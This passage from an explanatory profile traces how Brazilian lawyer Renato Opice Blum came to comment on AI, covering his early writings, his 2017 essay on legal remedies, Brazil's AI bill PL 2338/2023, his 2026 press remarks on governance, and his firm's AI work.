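Even the newest profile probably contains some old wording, since it credits him with "more than 20 years" in the field when he had started his firm 29 years earlier. It is also short, so he may still hold posts that it leaves out, such as the presidency of ABPDados.

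## How did he come to comment on artificial intelligence?

Opice Blum was writing about AI by 2017, five years before ChatGPT made it a concern for most companies. He came to the subject through an earlier interest in whether Brazilian law could cope with new technology. His AI-related roles at the bar association and IASP seem to have come later.

### From virtual reality to AI

The table shows what he published on new technologies between 2016 and 2018, according to the Opice Blum website. The titles are translated from Portuguese.

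| Year | Title | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Brazil lacks a legal position on the use of new technologies and services" | *Consultor Jurídico* |
| 2016 | "2017, the year of virtual reality, requires attention and care" | *Consultor Jurídico* |
| 2017 | "Are we prepared to deal with technology's novelties?" | *Consultor Jurídico* |
| 2017 | "Blockchain should attack bureaucracy from the edges" | *Consultor Jurídico* |
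| 2017 | "Augmented reality and artificial intelligence", with Juliana Abrusio | The firm's anniversary collection |
| 2018 | "Artificial intelligence: legal observations on a rising technology" | *Direito, tecnologia e inovação* |
| 2018 | "Sharing and commercial use of data", with A. Z. Coelho and S. Schuch | *Contraponto Jurídico* |

*Consultor Jurídico* is a legal news site. Going by the titles, AI was at first one of several new technologies that interested Opice Blum, along with virtual reality and blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The "services" in the first title may be apps such as WhatsApp, which Brazilian judges had blocked more than once by mid-2016.

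The chapter he wrote with Abrusio starts on page 9 of the anniversary collection, so it probably opened the book. It covers both AI and augmented reality, which lays digital images over a view of the real world, in only 14 pages. The 2018 chapter has 18 pages on AI alone. The word "observations" in its title suggests a survey of legal questions more than a single argument. It appeared in a collection edited by Leonardo Parentoni and two colleagues, three years before the European Commission proposed its AI Act.

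### His 2017 essay on legal remedies

He wrote about AI early, but so did other Brazilian lawyers. In *Desafios da Advocacia em face das Exigências do Mercado*, Silva and Novaes (2017) introduced a yearbook from CESA, an association of law firms, by asking whether letting AI draft contracts and court filings suits the dignity of the profession. Five of the yearbook's contributions have AI or "cognitive computing" in their titles.

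Opice Blum's own essay in the yearbook, which is missing from his firm's list, explains at some length how he thought lawyers should deal with technology that legislators had not foreseen, though it does not discuss AI.

His starting point was that law rarely gets ahead of events. Specialists warn of a problem, but Congress acts only after it arrives. He thought Congress sometimes acted too slowly on technology and sometimes too hastily, and that the resulting laws were often ambiguous or incomplete. His examples included the cybercrime law and the Marco Civil.

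But a person whose rights are violated can go to court even if no special law covers the case. The lawyer must then choose a remedy that fits the harm, which is what Opice Blum means by the "dosage" in his title. He put most weight on urgent orders, which a judge can give before the full trial, because harmful material spreads so fast online. He also discussed the special actions the constitution provides. For instance, people arrested after police searched their phone apps without a judge's permission have sought habeas corpus, and another constitutional action restored WhatsApp after a judge blocked it.

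In the essay, Opice Blum called the Marco Civil's switch from simple notices to court orders a glaring step backwards that left victims more vulnerable. He also objected that an order had to identify exactly where the unlawful material was. He worried that Brazil still had no data protection law as more household objects were going online.

Overall, he considered Brazilian law "robust" in its remedies, and had once estimated that it covered 95% of conduct involving technology. He left open whether there would be any legal remedy if WhatsApp's owners themselves decided to block its use, since a company that withdraws its own service may not be violating anyone's rights. Businesses that depend on another company's AI model now have a similar problem.

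His approach suits some harms from AI better than others. Someone who appears in a fake video knows about it and can ask a judge to have it taken down. But a job applicant unfairly marked down by a computer program may never find out, and so may never sue. For harms like this, it makes more sense to require companies to test their systems before using them, which is much of the purpose of an AI law.

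### A question about self-driving cars

By October 2022 he was discussing AI regulation with one of the people working on it. The Brazilian bar's national law school and La Sapienza university held a course in Rome that month on "digital constitutionalism", a movement to protect fundamental rights online and limit the power of large technology companies. *Desafios do Constitucionalismo Digital*, his firm's account of the course, says he moderated the panel on AI and its regulation. The speakers were Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, and Giuseppe Colaiacomo, a professor at La Sapienza.

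Cueva was then chairing a commission of jurists that was drafting an AI law for the Senate. Opice Blum was not a member. He asked the justice whether Brazilian courts were ready for questions such as the ethics of self-driving cars' decisions. The discussion also covered the slowness of legislators and the fear of holding back technology as obstacles to regulating AI.

If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, a court can probably award compensation under existing law, since Brazil's consumer code makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A harder question is what the car should have done if every option would have hurt someone. Engineers settle much of that before the car is sold, and a judge who sees one accident at a time is badly placed to review their choice. As moderator, Opice Blum was there mainly to ask questions, and the firm's account does not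 give his own answer to the one about cars.

### The AI bill

The commission delivered its draft in December 2022. The following year Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, turned it into Bill PL 2338/2023, and the Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024.

Under the bill, the obligations on an AI system depend largely on how people use it. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low risk when it unlocks a phone but high risk when used for mass surveillance in public places. The bill also sets up a national system for regulating AI. Paula Guedes, of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told the outlet that the text guaranteed the minimum needed for AI to be used safely, and that the Chamber of Deputies should handle further amendments and subjects. The Senate sent the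 bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

Who pays when AI causes harm is one of the most important questions for Opice Blum's clients. Pacheco's original bill would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault. The Senate's version relies mostly on the consumer and civil codes, with some help for victims who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system. That is closer to the approach of his 2017 essay, in which lawyers rely mostly on existing law.

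It is unclear whether he supports the bill or has given evidence to Congress about it. His known appearances there, in 2011 and 2015, concerned earlier laws.

### What he told the press in 2026

Two articles from the autumn of 2026 present him as a commentator on AI for a general or business audience. The first, *Renato Opice Blum alerta sobre os riscos e a responsabilidade* (2026), appeared on 17 September in Kátia Flávia's column in the entertainment section of Jornal de Brasília. Its headline presents him as warning about the risks of using AI and the responsibility that comes with it. According to the summary, he explains how companies and users should deal with errors, personal data and responsibility.

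These are ordinary problems for a company that uses AI. Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer. The customer would have a good case, because the consumer code generally holds businesses to their offers, and the shop might then try to recover the money from its software supplier. An employee can cause a data problem just as easily by pasting a client's file into a public chatbot. Depending on what is in the file and what the chatbot's owner does with it, the employer may have broken the LGPD.

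The second article, Money Report's *Quem souber combinar IA, governança e talento humano terá vantagem competitiva* (2026), reports what he said at an event on different generations at work. He said that every business owner today needs, at a minimum, an organisation based on governance. He also said that governance, once a project with a beginning and an end, had become a permanent activity that has to keep up with technology.

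The article does not explain what this involves. For AI, it usually means deciding which tools employees may use and what data they may enter, and making someone responsible for checking the results. It makes sense to keep doing this because a supplier can change its AI model at any time, and a tool that was reliable in March may behave differently in June. The advice also suits his firm, which sells compliance work, staff training and outsourced data protection officers, and can earn continuing fees from clients who follow it.

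According to Money Report, he also sees governance as a strategic advantage that goes beyond compliance with rules. This is harder to reconcile with his calling it the minimum. If every company needs governance, having it will not set a company apart for long unless its governance is much better than its competitors'.

His other main point was that AI already lets people early in their careers do certain tasks at a level once associated with more experienced colleagues. He wanted companies to combine the experience of older employees with the speed and technical ease of younger ones. In a law firm, a junior lawyer might use AI to draft a contract in minutes, and a senior lawyer would check whether the clauses were valid and served the client.

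Alexandre Zavaglia Coelho, evidently the A. Z. Coelho who wrote about data with Opice Blum in 2018, had made a related argument in the CESA yearbook. Drawing on three economists, he wrote that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines make prediction cheaper. Neither argument shows how junior staff will acquire that judgement if AI does the work their seniors learned from. Opice Blum said that AI creates a new situation for training people, but the article reports no solution.

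He ended by offering a choice between surfing the "tsunami" of AI and waiting for it to arrive, which treats its arrival as inevitable. That is reasonable advice for a single company, which cannot stop its competitors from using AI and can only decide how well to prepare. It is less useful to a legislator, who might be able to slow the technology down or rule out some uses.

In nearly everything he is known to have said about AI, he speaks as an adviser to companies, and his concerns are who is liable, what happens to personal data and how a business should organise itself. Neither the Money Report article nor his question in Rome touches on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The headline and summary in Jornal de Brasília do not point to these subjects either. This is weak evidence of what he thinks about them, since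 a business event or a newspaper column on everyday use would give him little reason to bring them up.

### Who does the firm's AI work?

Opice Blum speaks about AI in public, but his colleagues seem to handle much of the firm's work on it. Legal 500 names Fabretti as the contact for AI, and its technology ranking says Bruno also focuses on AI and data protection. Opice Blum heads both practices, so he is probably involved in some AI matters, but neither entry links him to a particular one.

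In May 2024, his profile on the Opice Blum website listed 23 areas of practice, including blockchain, digital banking and electoral law, but not AI. Parts of the profile were already out of date, so he may well have been doing more AI work than it shows.

The clearest example of the firm's own AI work is for Wide Labs, a Brazilian AI company. Legal 500 reports that the firm helped prepare the legal documents for the public launch of the company's generative AI chatbot, but does not name the lawyers involved. Such documents would normally include terms of use and a privacy notice, similar to those the firm has long written for websites.

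Ricardo Campos, another lawyer at the firm who spoke on regulation, also taught at the university in Frankfurt. He was a partner in October 2022, when he spoke in Rome about hate speech and the liability of online platforms. He also appears to have been a guest at a Senate hearing on AI regulation.
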